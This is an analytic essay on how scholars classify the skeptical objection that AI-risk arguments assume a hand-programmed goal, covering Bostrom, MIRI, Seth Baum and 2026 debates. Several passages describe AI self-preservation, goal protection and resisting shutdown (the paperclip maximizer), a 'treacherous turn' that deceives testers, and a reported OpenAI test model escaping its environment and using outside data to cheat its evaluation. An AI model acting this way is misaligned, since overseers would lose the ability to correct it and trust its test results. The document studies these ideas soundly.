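# How scholars of AI-risk skepticism classify the programmed-goal objection

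## What the programmed-goal objection says, and its different versions

AI-risk skepticism is doubt that advanced artificial intelligence poses a large or catastrophic danger, or that the danger deserves attention now. The danger usually involves superintelligence, which is AI much more capable than humans in nearly all cognitive domains. People who warn about it argue that such a system might pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and that humans might then be unable to correct it or switch it off. Skeptics have many replies, including that superintelligence is impossible or very far off, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. A small academic literature classifies these replies and tries to judge them.

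Critics often reply that warnings about AI risk assume a machine with a single goal written in by its programmers. They say nobody would build such a machine and that it is nothing like the learning systems companies make. We call this the programmed-goal objection. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun have both argued along these lines for years.

People still make the objection. Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist who has worked on AI since the 1970s, made a version of it in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay in the magazine Persuasion. He argues that computers have no goals apart from their instructions. He says a superintelligent computer would wait for input, and if it departed from its user's intentions, that would be a "bug" and not a goal of its own. On 8 October 2026 he told the editor Claire Lehmann, in *AI Doomers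 Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that fears of AI systems rising up against humanity were "complete and absolute nonsense".

Kaplan is making a claim about what computers are like. Someone else might accept it or reject it and still say that the people who warn about AI have made a bad assumption, or that engineers are too sensible to build the machine in the story. At least five separate claims pass under the objection's name:

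1. The arguments for AI risk assume a machine with one hand-written goal.
2. Competent engineers would not build such a machine.
3. Drives such as self-preservation appear in a machine only if someone programs them in.
4. A truly intelligent system would understand what its makers meant.
5. An intelligent system would revise a bad goal.

The division into separate claims is original to this reference. Critics tend to combine several of the claims, and a reply to one often does not answer the others.

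### Goals, means and paperclips

Most of the vocabulary for assessing these claims comes from *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to a final goal. For most people, filing a tax return is an instrumental goal.

One of the two theses Bostrom defends, the orthogonality thesis, holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go together with nearly any final goal, where "intelligence" means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The thesis concerns what is possible in principle, and Bostrom adds that it does not follow that engineers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they liked. He also considers the reply that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and feel bound by them. He answers that even if such truths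 exist and would move anyone who fully grasped them, a system could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. This is fair enough if the question is which systems could be dangerous, since a superb planner is dangerous whether or not it is wise. But a critic who means something richer by "intelligent" will feel that Bostrom has changed the subject, and much of the disagreement about claims 4 and 5 comes from this difference in meaning.

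According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means. Bostrom's list of these means includes staying in operation, keeping one's current final goals, becoming smarter, and acquiring better technology and more resources.

The standard illustration is a superintelligent agent whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Nobody gave it a wish to survive, and it has no hostility toward people. But switching it off or rewriting its goal would result in fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to acquire more metal and energy, and to act against humans, because they might interfere and their bodies contain matter it could use. Bostrom picks such an arbitrary goal because the same reasoning applies if paperclips are replaced with digits of pi or grains of sand.

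Giving an agent a more modest goal does not obviously help. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make only 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to recheck the count, as long as doing so didn't interfere with anything else it cared about.

Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, still lists the paperclip machine first among the scenarios he finds preposterous. It is preposterous as a literal forecast, but the inference from "almost any goal" to "these means" needs a separate answer. The blogger Arepo (2026) attempts one in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that writers have used the concept too loosely to get real predictions from it, and that even on its best reading it predicts the behavior of AI systems poorly. Bostrom claims only that many agents are likely to seek these means in a wide range of situations, and he allows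 that powerful rivals could complicate the picture in ways nobody understands well. How strong the tendency is, and in which systems, remains open.

### Written goals and learned goals

A machine can acquire a goal, or something that looks like one, in several ways, and the objection relies on the differences between them.

Programmers can write an AI system's goal by hand. In a traditional chess engine, the code defines what counts as winning, and the program searches for moves that lead there. Anyone can find the engine's goal by reading the code.

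Programmers can instead write only a reward, which is a rule for scoring behavior, and let training shape a neural network toward whatever scores well. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, playing against itself. It started from scratch and far surpassed every human player in three days. The scoring rule is in the code, but the network's choice of moves depends on a very large set of numbers that training adjusted and no person wrote.

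The remaining way is to have a network learn its behavior from data. A language model begins by learning to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of human writing. People still write the score by hand, but it measures only how accurately the model predicts, not whether it is helpful or wants anything in particular.

Current leading systems combine learning from data with learning from reward. Developers first train a network on text. They then train it further on people's judgments of its answers and on tasks with checkable results, such as writing software that must pass tests. Finally, a user types an instruction. Programmers never write a final goal into the system, so the skeptics are right about how these systems work.

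It is less clear that this is reassuring. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, starts from the same fact. MIRI's main complaint in *The Problem* is that developers "grow" modern AI systems instead of designing them. Developers choose the learning process, but it produces internal machinery they cannot read. MIRI distinguishes the problem of choosing the right goal for a system (outer alignment) from the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system at all (inner alignment). It compares training an AI to evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans for reproductive success, and humans ended up liking sugar and fat, which served that end until people invented junk food.

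MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic of the two. It argues that developers are not on course for a "be careful what you wish for" disaster, because they cannot yet reliably give a system the goal they choose. So one of the most alarmed organizations in the field agrees with a point skeptics might make, that the obedient, literal-minded machine is not the main worry. MIRI worries instead that trained systems will acquire stable goals their developers did not intend. Its case relies heavily on an analogy with evolution, though, and MIRI itself grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection. The analogy cannot settle the question, which has to be answered by studying trained systems.

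The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2026) thinks the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat, still applies to AI. In *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, a book extract that Live Science published on 5 December 2026, Walsh's Midas is a user who gives an advanced system a poorly thought-out prompt. If Walsh is right, the badly stated goal now comes from the prompt instead of the source code, and it makes little difference that no programmer wrote it.

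### Drives, understanding and second thoughts

Kaplan makes claim 3, that drives appear only if someone programs them in. The paperclip case is a direct reply, because the agent resists shutdown even though its design includes no survival instinct. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" for this reason, since it suggests an inner urge. People file their taxes without feeling a drive to do so, because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

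Kaplan's essay includes a good test of the point. During a security evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and took information from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards against such behavior and told the model to attempt advanced attacks. The model found that Hugging Face's material could help it cheat on the evaluation, used it, and reported back. Kaplan takes this as proof that AI systems have no goals of their own, since the model only finished its task. He is right that no new final goal appeared, but the instrumental convergence thesis does not require one. An assigned goal was enough to lead the model out of its test environment and into another company's computers. The case is weak evidence for more dramatic claims, because the model had been told to attack, and it doesn't show whether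 a system would resist being switched off.

Claim 4, that an intelligent system would understand what its makers meant, has become more plausible as a description of machines. When Kaplan tells his self-driving car to take him to the grocery store, it works out that he means the local Safeway, unlike a genie that takes every word literally. In Bostrom's framework, though, a system can know what someone wants without being moved by it, as a con artist understands his victim's wishes but doesn't act for the victim's sake. MIRI similarly argues that a system can give the answers its developers want on an ethics exam without holding the values those answers express. Claim 4 is therefore reassuring only if training has made the system's behavior depend on what people mean, and not merely made it able to tell what they mean. Skeptics need to give a reason to think training has done this, and their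 opponents need a better reason to doubt it than the mere possibility that it hasn't.

Some critics assert the condition outright. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told El País in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes her remark in its introduction. The remark goes beyond claim 4 because it is about caring.

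It also sits close to claim 5, that an intelligent system would revise a bad goal. Bostrom's answer is that an agent judges any proposed change by the goals it has now. A paperclip maximizer that considers becoming a poet will foresee fewer paperclips and decline. He does not say that agents never change their final goals, and he gives four kinds of case in which they might:

- to win the trust of partners who can inspect those goals;
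- because others have preferences about what the agent wants;
- because the agent already has a final goal of becoming a certain sort of agent;
- because storing a complicated goal costs more than it is worth.

People's goals also change in less calculated ways, as when someone decides to have a child, expecting to come to love it. The exceptions show that goals can change, but they give no reason to expect change toward what humans would call a better goal, which claim 5 requires.

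### Three verdicts and a test statement

Scholars who classify skeptical objections also judge them to be substantive critiques, misreadings or rhetorical moves. A substantive critique gives a real reason to doubt something that the risk argument needs. A misreading attributes to the people who warn about AI a view they do not hold or do not depend on. A rhetorical move is an objection whose user has an aim other than finding the truth, such as protecting a business or making opponents look silly.

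These verdicts are compatible because they rest on different evidence. An AI company's spokesman who says that paperclip stories assume a programmed goal could be misstating Bostrom and serving his employer, and still be right that learned systems call for a new argument. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes roughly this separation in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He sets out to answer Pinker's "meaty arguments" first, then turns to the charge that Pinker's public writing on AI has been dishonorable. A reader who accepts the charge still has to deal with the arguments. The same holds when a skeptic turns to psychology. Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) argues that such thought experiments reveal less about AI than about human intuitions and fears. They may well reveal our fears, but the inference in them could still be sound.

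To compare the schemes fairly, one fixed sentence will stand for the objection under each of them:

> The danger argument assumes a machine with one programmed goal, and nobody would build that.

The sentence sounds like a single thought, but it joins claim 1, which is about texts, to claim 2, which is about engineers.

The AI-risk literature partly supports the claim that its arguments assume programmed goals. Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, wrote that the designers of a superintelligence would specify its original motivations. In a 2012 paper he still thought it probably easier to build a machine that values only the digits of pi than one with humane values. But that paper gives three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do, and only one supposes that programmers successfully set its goal. Another supposes that the system inherits its motives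 from a human brain copied into software. Bostrom offers the third, instrumental convergence, for cases where we know almost nothing about the final goals. His argument does require an agent with fairly stable final goals of some kind, whether programmed or learned. Attacking that assumption would be a stronger objection than attacking the programming.

Reading alone can't settle the second half of the objection, which depends on what companies train, what customers ask for and how careless the least careful developer is. The word "nobody" means that a single exception would make it false. It is close to true if it refers only to final goals written by hand into leading systems. But it is doubtful as a claim about machines that doggedly pursue an assigned objective through obstacles, since, as MIRI points out, the leading companies are trying to build such machines because they are useful.

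## Seth Baum on skepticism as a political tool

Calling an objection a rhetorical move requires showing that the speaker had an aim other than the truth. Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, developed a vocabulary for this in his 2018 paper *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*. Logan and Braga (2020) reprinted the paper in *AI and the Singularity*, alongside essays for and against the idea that machines will surpass human intelligence.

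Baum asks whether companies and others could use doubt about superintelligence the way tobacco companies used doubt that smoking causes lung cancer. He says near the start that he is not trying to settle whether the skeptics are right, and he later allows that skepticism could turn out to be correct and that regulating AI could do more harm than good.

### Two kinds of public doubt

Baum distinguishes intellectual skepticism, which is public doubt meant to improve understanding of a question, from politicized skepticism, which is public doubt meant to achieve some other outcome. That outcome is often avoiding regulation, but Baum's examples also include religious activists who dispute evolution and governments that cast doubt on events that embarrass them.

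The definition depends on aims, so a false claim can count as intellectual skepticism and a true one as politicized. The category doesn't depend on sincerity either. Baum points out that people can voice honest doubts for political reasons, and that political interests can shape an honest belief without the believer noticing.

The category is very broad. Baum lists career advancement and making the world a better place among scholars' common non-intellectual aims. By that standard, almost anyone who speaks publicly about AI risk has mixed aims, including people who warn of extinction because they want to prevent it. The label is informative only when a non-intellectual aim has influenced the argument, for example by fixing the conclusion before the analysis began. Baum treats that as the serious fault and asks everyone in the debate to put analysis first.

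### The tobacco precedent

In 1954 the tobacco industry formed the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to make it seem that scientists were still debating whether smoking caused cancer. Its head, C. C. Little, was a decorated geneticist and former president of the University of Michigan who believed that genetic weakness caused cancer. The evidence against tobacco was already substantial, though less conclusive than it is now, and the industry used the remaining uncertainty to get major media to present the question as open. It kept funding such work for decades. In 2006 a US federal court found that the companies had conspired to deceive the public, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2009.

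Little is hard to classify under Baum's scheme because he may have believed what he said. His own doubts could have been intellectual skepticism while the committee that employed him was practicing the politicized kind.

The same approach later appeared in disputes over acid rain, global warming and industrial chemicals. In a 2017 study that Baum cites, Supran and Oreskes found that ExxonMobil expressed much more doubt about climate change in newspaper advertisements than in its internal communications and peer-reviewed papers. This is unusually good evidence of intent, because the study compares what one company told different audiences.

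The strategy only has to make the question look unsettled, not win the argument. It helps that journalists like to present two sides, scientists stress what they don't yet know, and many regulators must show firm evidence of harm before they can act. Money also helps. The tuna industry once spent $25 million on advertisements against research linking tuna, mercury and neurological disease, more than Philippe Grandjean, one of the researchers it criticized, had received in mercury grants over his career.

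Baum thinks politicized doubt about superintelligence could work even better than these campaigns. The people who know the technology best are often the people building it, as if the agronomists who grow tobacco had also done the cancer research. Computer scientists have long doubted grand predictions about AI, so an industry would not need to hire skeptics. Some of the companies involved also run the search engines and social networks where the public gets its information.

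Baum's remaining reason is that uncertainty about superintelligence is hard to resolve, since nobody can study it before it exists. Climate projections rest on fairly simple physics, he says, while AI projections rest on contested ideas about intelligence. This weakens the tobacco comparison as much as it strengthens it, because scientists had independent evidence that smoking causes cancer, which is why the industry's doubts look so bad in retrospect. The comparison is a decent guide to how companies with risky, profitable products behave, but it provides no evidence that superintelligence is such a product.

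### The field's reputation

Politicized doubt can also serve to protect the reputation and funding of AI research. Early researchers made grand predictions that failed, and after the critical Lighthill report of 1973, the British Science Research Council slashed its support for the field. Another slump followed the enthusiasm of the 1980s. People who lived through one of these slumps, known as "AI winters", have a reason to play down talk of superintelligence, which might raise expectations that the field cannot meet.

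Unlike a tobacco company, which denies that its product is dangerous, an AI researcher worried about another AI winter denies that the product will be powerful. Baum finds less documentation for this kind of politicization than for the corporate kind. He also thought it had weakened by 2018, when researchers had plenty of work and the boom rested on real accomplishments.

### Where the objection appears among the arguments

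Baum sorts the skeptics' arguments separately, by what they conclude:

- **Superintelligence cannot be built.** Selmer Bringsjord argues that it would need a more advanced class of computing than humans or existing AI could produce. Drew McDermott thinks machines might exceed human intelligence, but not massively. The philosopher David Chalmers disputes both arguments.
- **It is not imminent enough to merit attention.** Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Oren Etzioni thought it unlikely within 25 years. Kate Crawford argued that it distracts from the harm existing AI does. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell reply to Etzioni that the problem deserves attention now even if it is more than 25 years away.
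- **It would probably not be catastrophic.** Ben Goertzel, a developer of general-purpose AI, thinks its builders would have good opportunities to check its values. Bieger, Thórisson and Wang argue that developers could train its precursors to have safe ones.

Baum's closest match to the programmed-goal objection is in the last group and comes from the philosopher John Searle. Baum reports that Searle argued a superintelligent machine would be unconscious, so it could not decide for itself to attack humanity and would cause harm only if humans explicitly programmed it to.

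Searle's original, a 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, differs slightly. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) reproduces the relevant passage. Searle argues that a malicious superintelligence should worry us only if its malice is real, that real motivation requires consciousness, and that computers are not conscious. He adds that it is "easy to imagine" a conscious person programming robots to kill everyone in sight.

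Searle accepts claim 3 of the objection, that drives appear in a machine only if someone puts them there. He comes close to rejecting claim 2, that competent engineers would not build the dangerous machine, since he can easily imagine someone who would. The passage does not depend on the machine having a single goal.

Baum replies only briefly, noting that Bostrom held that superintelligence could be dangerous whether or not it is conscious. The 2015 MIRI article includes a fuller answer from Russell, who says the worry is about the system's ability to make good decisions, as measured by its utility function (the rule that ranks outcomes). If the utility function depends on only some features of an outcome, the system can set the others to whatever values best serve the ones it is scored on, and it will often push them to extremes. If people care about one of the neglected features, the result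 can be terrible for them without any malice. For instance, a delivery network scored only on speed and cost would make any amount of noise to save a second.

Russell introduces this by saying that the utility function is, "presumably, specified by the human designer". So a prominent answer to Searle contains the assumption that the programmed-goal objection attacks. The mathematics doesn't depend on that assumption, though. A learned objective that omits something people care about causes the same problem if the system optimizes it hard enough.

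MIRI said Searle's review was a misreading because he had matched Bostrom to a stereotype of panic about evil robots. Baum lists Searle's argument as one position in a debate without judging it. Neither accuses Searle of an ulterior motive.

The optimism of Bieger and his colleagues depends on AI systems being trained instead of programmed, so by 2018 the literature had a skeptical argument suited to learned goals. Since MIRI finds the same fact alarming, a critic who only points out that modern systems learn their behavior has not given a reason to prefer either view.

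### Three hints in 2018

Baum found no advertising campaigns against concern about superintelligence, and few attacks on the scholars who voiced it. Etzioni included a quotation comparing Bostrom to Donald Trump but then apologized for it. Much of the debate took place in peer-reviewed journals and had a constructive tone. Baum did see hints of politicization among three kinds of people.

Baum first considers AI academics as a group that might use skepticism politically. He cites the computer scientist Peter Bentley, who in 2018 derided beliefs about superintelligence and urged readers to marvel at the skill of the specialists who build AI. Baum thinks this suggests that Bentley wanted to protect the field. It might, but a computer scientist could admire his colleagues and also think superintelligence is a fantasy.

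Steven Pinker is the main case among public intellectuals. Observers including the mathematician Olle Häggström had likened Pinker's remarks to politicized climate skepticism. Baum considers the remarks flawed and poorly informed, and suspects that Pinker put his broader story of human progress ahead of the analysis. He also says that nobody has documented Pinker's motives. Baum therefore has evidence only of poor reasoning, which has many causes, and overconfidence outside one's own subject is a common one.

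Baum names the corporate leaders Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook. A journalist had suggested that Zuckerberg wanted the public to think of software as friendly and tame. Baum acknowledges that the suggestion may be conjecture.

None of the three cases is supported by evidence like the ExxonMobil comparison, and Baum's conclusion is suitably modest. In a web summary also titled *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, GCRI qualified the corporate hints with the phrase "not to any significant extent".

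### Filing the test statement

The test statement ("The danger argument assumes a machine with one programmed goal, and nobody would build that") fits Baum's groups of arguments poorly. It is an objection to one premise of the danger argument, and someone could accept it and still think, on other grounds, that superintelligence is possible, near and catastrophic. It probably fits best in the last group, next to Searle, since most people who say it mean to reassure.

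We can't classify the programmed-goal objection as intellectual or politicized skepticism until we know who is raising it and why. If a doctoral student raises it in a seminar because she has read Bostrom and thinks the premise is false, that is intellectual skepticism. If a lobbyist who has never wondered whether it is true raises it at a legislative hearing to stop a bill, that is politicized skepticism, even if the objection happens to be right. A senior professor might raise it partly from conviction and partly because he remembers losing his funding, and Baum's account allows for both aims at once. The lobbyist might also quote the student, using her honest doubt for a purpose she never intended.

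The objection is worded the same way each time, so its wording alone cannot determine its category. The paper classifies speakers and their aims, and sorts arguments only in its brief survey of the debate.

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by where it came from. Baum does not commit it, because he never says that politicized claims are false. But his readers could easily commit it, since his main examples are campaigns whose claims turned out to be false.

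A speaker's motives still matter when listeners cannot check a claim themselves, because they then rely on the speaker's honesty, and a speaker with a financial interest deserves less trust. This applies fairly strongly to a company's private forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, but only weakly to the programmed-goal objection. Anyone can check the objection by reading the risk literature and learning how developers train current systems, so it would be no weaker even if every executive who made it had been lying.

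### The forecast and the 2026 midterms

In GCRI's *October Newsletter* of 2018, Baum saw "potential for much more" politicization if AI became profitable, "especially if government regulation becomes a serious prospect." He thought corporations would mainly cast doubt on the risks, though they might also deny that superintelligence was possible or claim that their own designs were safer than their rivals'. He also considered the reverse tactic, in which companies voice concern to look responsible and so avoid regulation, and compared it to greenwashing.

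New York passed an AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and in August 2025 a network of political committees called Leading the Future launched with about $100 million. The network supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) wrote that the committees backed by OpenAI and Andreessen's firm aim to block state rules and punish lawmakers who push them.

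A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries alone. In the most expensive race, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. AI committees spent a total of $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), published after the election. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed lost.

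These events confirm Baum's expectation that AI companies and their investors would spend large sums to fight regulation. They give less support to his forecast about skepticism, because a donor can oppose having fifty different state laws and still think superintelligence extremely dangerous. ExxonMobil expressed more doubt in public than it did internally, whereas OpenAI has publicly warned that its products could be existentially dangerous while its president funds a campaign against state regulation. The tobacco pattern also has no good equivalent of Anthropic, an AI company that funds the other side. Anthropic's spending might fit the greenwashing that Baum describes as a possibility, but only if the company is supporting safeguards in order to escape them, which campaign records cannot show.

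*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes the closest match to the forecast. Johnston reports social media campaigns against people who warn about AI, and argues that industry insiders and political groups have promoted the idea that their concern is a "psyop", a covert influence operation. He concedes that well-funded groups are also working hard to spread the message about AI risk. If Johnston is right, the politicized skepticism of 2026 consists largely of accusing worried people of political motives. The accusations he reports don't dispute anything about how AI systems work, so the question of programmed goals hardly arises.

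### The opposite charge

Baum noted that interested parties could politicize belief in superintelligence too, much as the fossil fuel industry could profit from exaggerated fear of nuclear power. He left that subject to future research. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, has since argued at length in Noema magazine that interested parties do this.

O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that it is no accident that the loudest warnings come from the people building the technology. By predicting catastrophe, executives like Sam Altman of OpenAI present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, who need enormous investment and little democratic interference, while attention drifts from harms AI already causes, such as the algorithmic management of warehouse workers. Instead of asking whether human-level AI is coming, O'Sullivan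 asks "who benefits from making us believe it is."

He is persuasive about attention and money, because a well-funded movement did help put extinction on governments' agendas, and researchers do follow grants. His evidence about intent is thinner, because it mostly shows that companies benefit. One of his examples also fits badly. He says the guardian role requires minimal regulation, but then complains that President Biden's executive order on AI placed its strictest duties on the largest models, which these companies make.

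The usual way to reconcile the two is regulatory capture, in which large firms welcome rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Andreessen made this accusation in 2023, in a passage that Fisher and Severini quote in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). He called one group of worried people "self-interested opportunists" who would gain from a cartel of approved AI vendors. Andreessen has since put $25 million behind the campaign for lighter regulation, so he has interests at stake too, but having an interest in an argument does not make it wrong.

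Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers such charges with evidence about motives. He says company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The timing of the leaders' warnings is strong evidence against a recent marketing scheme. It is weaker evidence against O'Sullivan, who traces these ideas back to the 1950s and says that corporations took them up later because they were useful. The ideas could be useful to corporations even if their leaders sincerely believed them.

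Others have made parts of the same charge. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, stresses that the warnings divert attention, while Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, stresses their advertising value. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, is a critic who accepts that the insiders mean what they say but denies that their sincerity gives anyone else a reason to agree. This complements the point about the lying executives, that a hidden motive doesn't make a claim false.

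O'Sullivan makes one claim that doesn't depend on motives. He lists utility functions and the paperclip machine among the products of a theory he calls "utterly disconnected from the actual development of AI systems". This is close to the programmed-goal objection. He also grants that the theorists clarified questions of control and long-term risk. The charge of disconnection deserves the same answer whether it comes from a critic of corporate power or a company's lobbyist.

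## Seth Baum on superintelligence misinformation, and the replies he cites

Baum's follow-up paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), is about false claims and how to stop them from spreading. His earlier paper was about politicized skepticism, which depends on what a speaker is trying to achieve rather than on whether the speaker is right.

Baum cites two definitions of misinformation. A dictionary defines it as "false or inaccurate information", and researchers who study it define it as information that people first present as true and later find to be false. Neither definition mentions intent, so even careful people can spread misinformation by mistake. Baum uses "disinformation" for cases where the speaker means to deceive.

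Baum thinks the stakes are unusually high because developers with the wrong ideas might build a catastrophic superintelligence, or might refuse to build a safe one that could have prevented some other catastrophe.

### Claims that are false now and claims that may prove false

Baum thinks some claims about superintelligence are already clearly false, just as the claim that vaccines cause autism is. Others are still disputed, and somebody must be wrong. He counts the mistaken side's claims as misinformation too, even though nobody can yet say which side is mistaken. He adds that there is probably a continuum between the two kinds of misinformation.

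One unresolved dispute Baum discusses is about safety testing. Bostrom worries that a superintelligence could trick its testers into believing it was safe, which he calls the "treacherous turn". Goertzel thinks developers could test the system before it became superintelligent, so an unsafe one would reveal this while it was still too weak to deceive them, a scenario known as the "sordid stumble". Baum says only one of these views can be correct for a given AI system, and the other would qualify as misinformation.

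This stretches the word "misinformation" a long way. If the losing side of every disagreement is misinformation, the term groups honest scholars who guess wrong about an open question with people who spread rumors about vaccines. Readers also can't use the label until someone resolves the dispute, and by then they no longer need it. It fits forecasts especially badly. A researcher who gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by some date has not said anything false if it does arrive by then, and careful people in this field mostly make claims of that kind.

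Baum offers a practical defense, saying that countering a false belief is a similar challenge whether or not experts have reached a consensus. That may be true of the psychology, since mistaken beliefs are hard to dislodge in either case, but anyone correcting a belief has to know that it is mistaken.

### The claim that nobody was building AGI

Baum's example of a clearly false statement comes from Pinker's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), a Popular Science article adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. Pinker wrote that, as far as he knew, there were "no projects to build an AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects). He reasoned that such a project would be "commercially dubious" and that the concept was "barely coherent".

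Baum's survey from the previous year had found 45 AGI projects in many countries, including DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014 for £400 million, and OpenAI, which then had $1 billion in pledged funding. Both said openly that they were working on AGI. There was also a project at Harvard, where Pinker teaches. Baum allows that Pinker may honestly not have known.

The survey shows that such projects existed, but not that the concept of AGI is coherent. Baum considers that settled as well, because AGI has an intellectual history, a research journal and a professional society. But a field can have all three and still be based on a confused idea. Pinker argues that intelligence is a collection of devices for solving particular problems, so it makes no sense to ask when a machine will exceed human-level intelligence. He may be wrong, but a list of companies doesn't refute his argument.

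The same article contains a full version of the programmed-goal objection, which Baum does not discuss. Pinker goes through the standard stories, in which a machine told to keep the water level steady behind a dam floods a town, and a machine told to make people happy puts them all on dopamine drips. He calls these stories "self-refuting" because, he argues, they require people clever enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe untested, and a machine that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what its makers meant. He adds that intelligence consists of choosing well among conflicting goals, so this ability is not an extra feature that engineers might forget to install.

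Elsewhere in the paper, Baum says that several of Pinker's remarks in *Enlightenment Now* are clearly misinformed, but he doesn't say which ones. He refers readers to Torres's *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* (2018). Torres, who studies threats to human survival, accuses Pinker of attacking "a small village of straw men", including a weak version of the worry about machines whose values differ from ours. Baum may have had the programmed-goal objection in mind when he cited Torres, but nothing he wrote confirms it.

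### Three replies about the structure of AI goals

Baum comes closest to the objection in a list of further examples that he chose not to analyze. One is "the structure of AI goals", for which he cites three replies, by Häggström, Luke Muehlhauser and Torres. The phrase is vague and could cover mistakes about whether a machine has one goal or many, which of its goals are final and which are instrumental, or how it came to have them.

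Häggström deals most directly with programming. *The AI meeting in Brussels last week* (2017) describes an October 2017 panel at the European Parliament where he spoke and Pinker was the main speaker. Pinker asked why anyone would program a machine with bad goals. Häggström answers that researchers worried about AI are already working on how to avoid bad goals, and that this is extremely difficult. Pinker also asked why anyone would be stupid enough to program in self-preservation at all costs. This annoyed Häggström, who had explained some 20 minutes earlier why self-preservation is likely to emerge in any sufficiently intelligent system even if no one programs it in.

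Häggström had been explaining instrumental convergence, which he credits to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro as well as to Bostrom. He later looked for weaknesses in their theory himself, in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). His correction is a good one. Critics can reject the theory, but those who say it depends on a programmed survival instinct misreport it, as Bostrom's 2012 paper shows.

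Häggström's answer to Pinker's other question is less useful against the objection as skeptics make it now. He accepts that programmers would choose the machine's goals and says only that choosing well is hard, which doesn't answer critics who think nobody writes goals into learning systems. But Pinker hadn't raised that point, since his question assumed there was a programmer.

Muehlhauser wrote for MIRI about a discussion on the website Edge. It began with a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, published as *The Myth Of AI* (2014), which compared the fear of all-powerful machines to superstitious ideas about gods. Several scientists and writers then commented. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), Muehlhauser corrects three of them:

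- The physicist Lee Smolin thought that the case for worry rested on Moore's law, the steady growth of computing power. Muehlhauser says that it doesn't, and that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than leading AI scientists did. In a survey, the median answer from those scientists gave it a 50% chance by 2050.
- Pinker said that stories of AI takeover project an "alpha-male psychology" onto machines. Muehlhauser replies that nobody at MIRI expects a despot, and falls back on instrumental convergence: taking over the world would help with almost any goal.
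- The technology writer Kevin Kelly did not see how an AI would benefit from making itself unalterable. Muehlhauser answers from the same thesis, which counts protecting one's present goals among the useful means.

These are good answers to people who think a dangerous machine would have to be malicious or selfish, but not to people who say it would have to be hand-programmed. Muehlhauser writes of "the goal we gave it" and of almost any goal function "you can specify", which is how critics say AI-risk writers think. His reasoning would apply equally to a goal that a system picked up in training and pursued steadily, but he did not make that argument, and the comments he was answering did not require it.

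Muehlhauser also allows that some of the commentators might have been responding to arguments they had heard from people outside MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford. If so, they described those arguments accurately, though they misdescribed the best-known case for worrying about AI.

The remaining reply is Torres's *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. It answers Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of Skeptic magazine, who had argued that an "evil" AI would need traits such as vengefulness, which no programmer would bother to include. Torres replies that construction workers destroy ant colonies without hating ants, and that a bulldozer with a shoe wedged against the throttle can wreck a city without feeling anything. The ant example answers Shermer's point about programmers because the harm does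 not come from any trait that a programmer could have left out.

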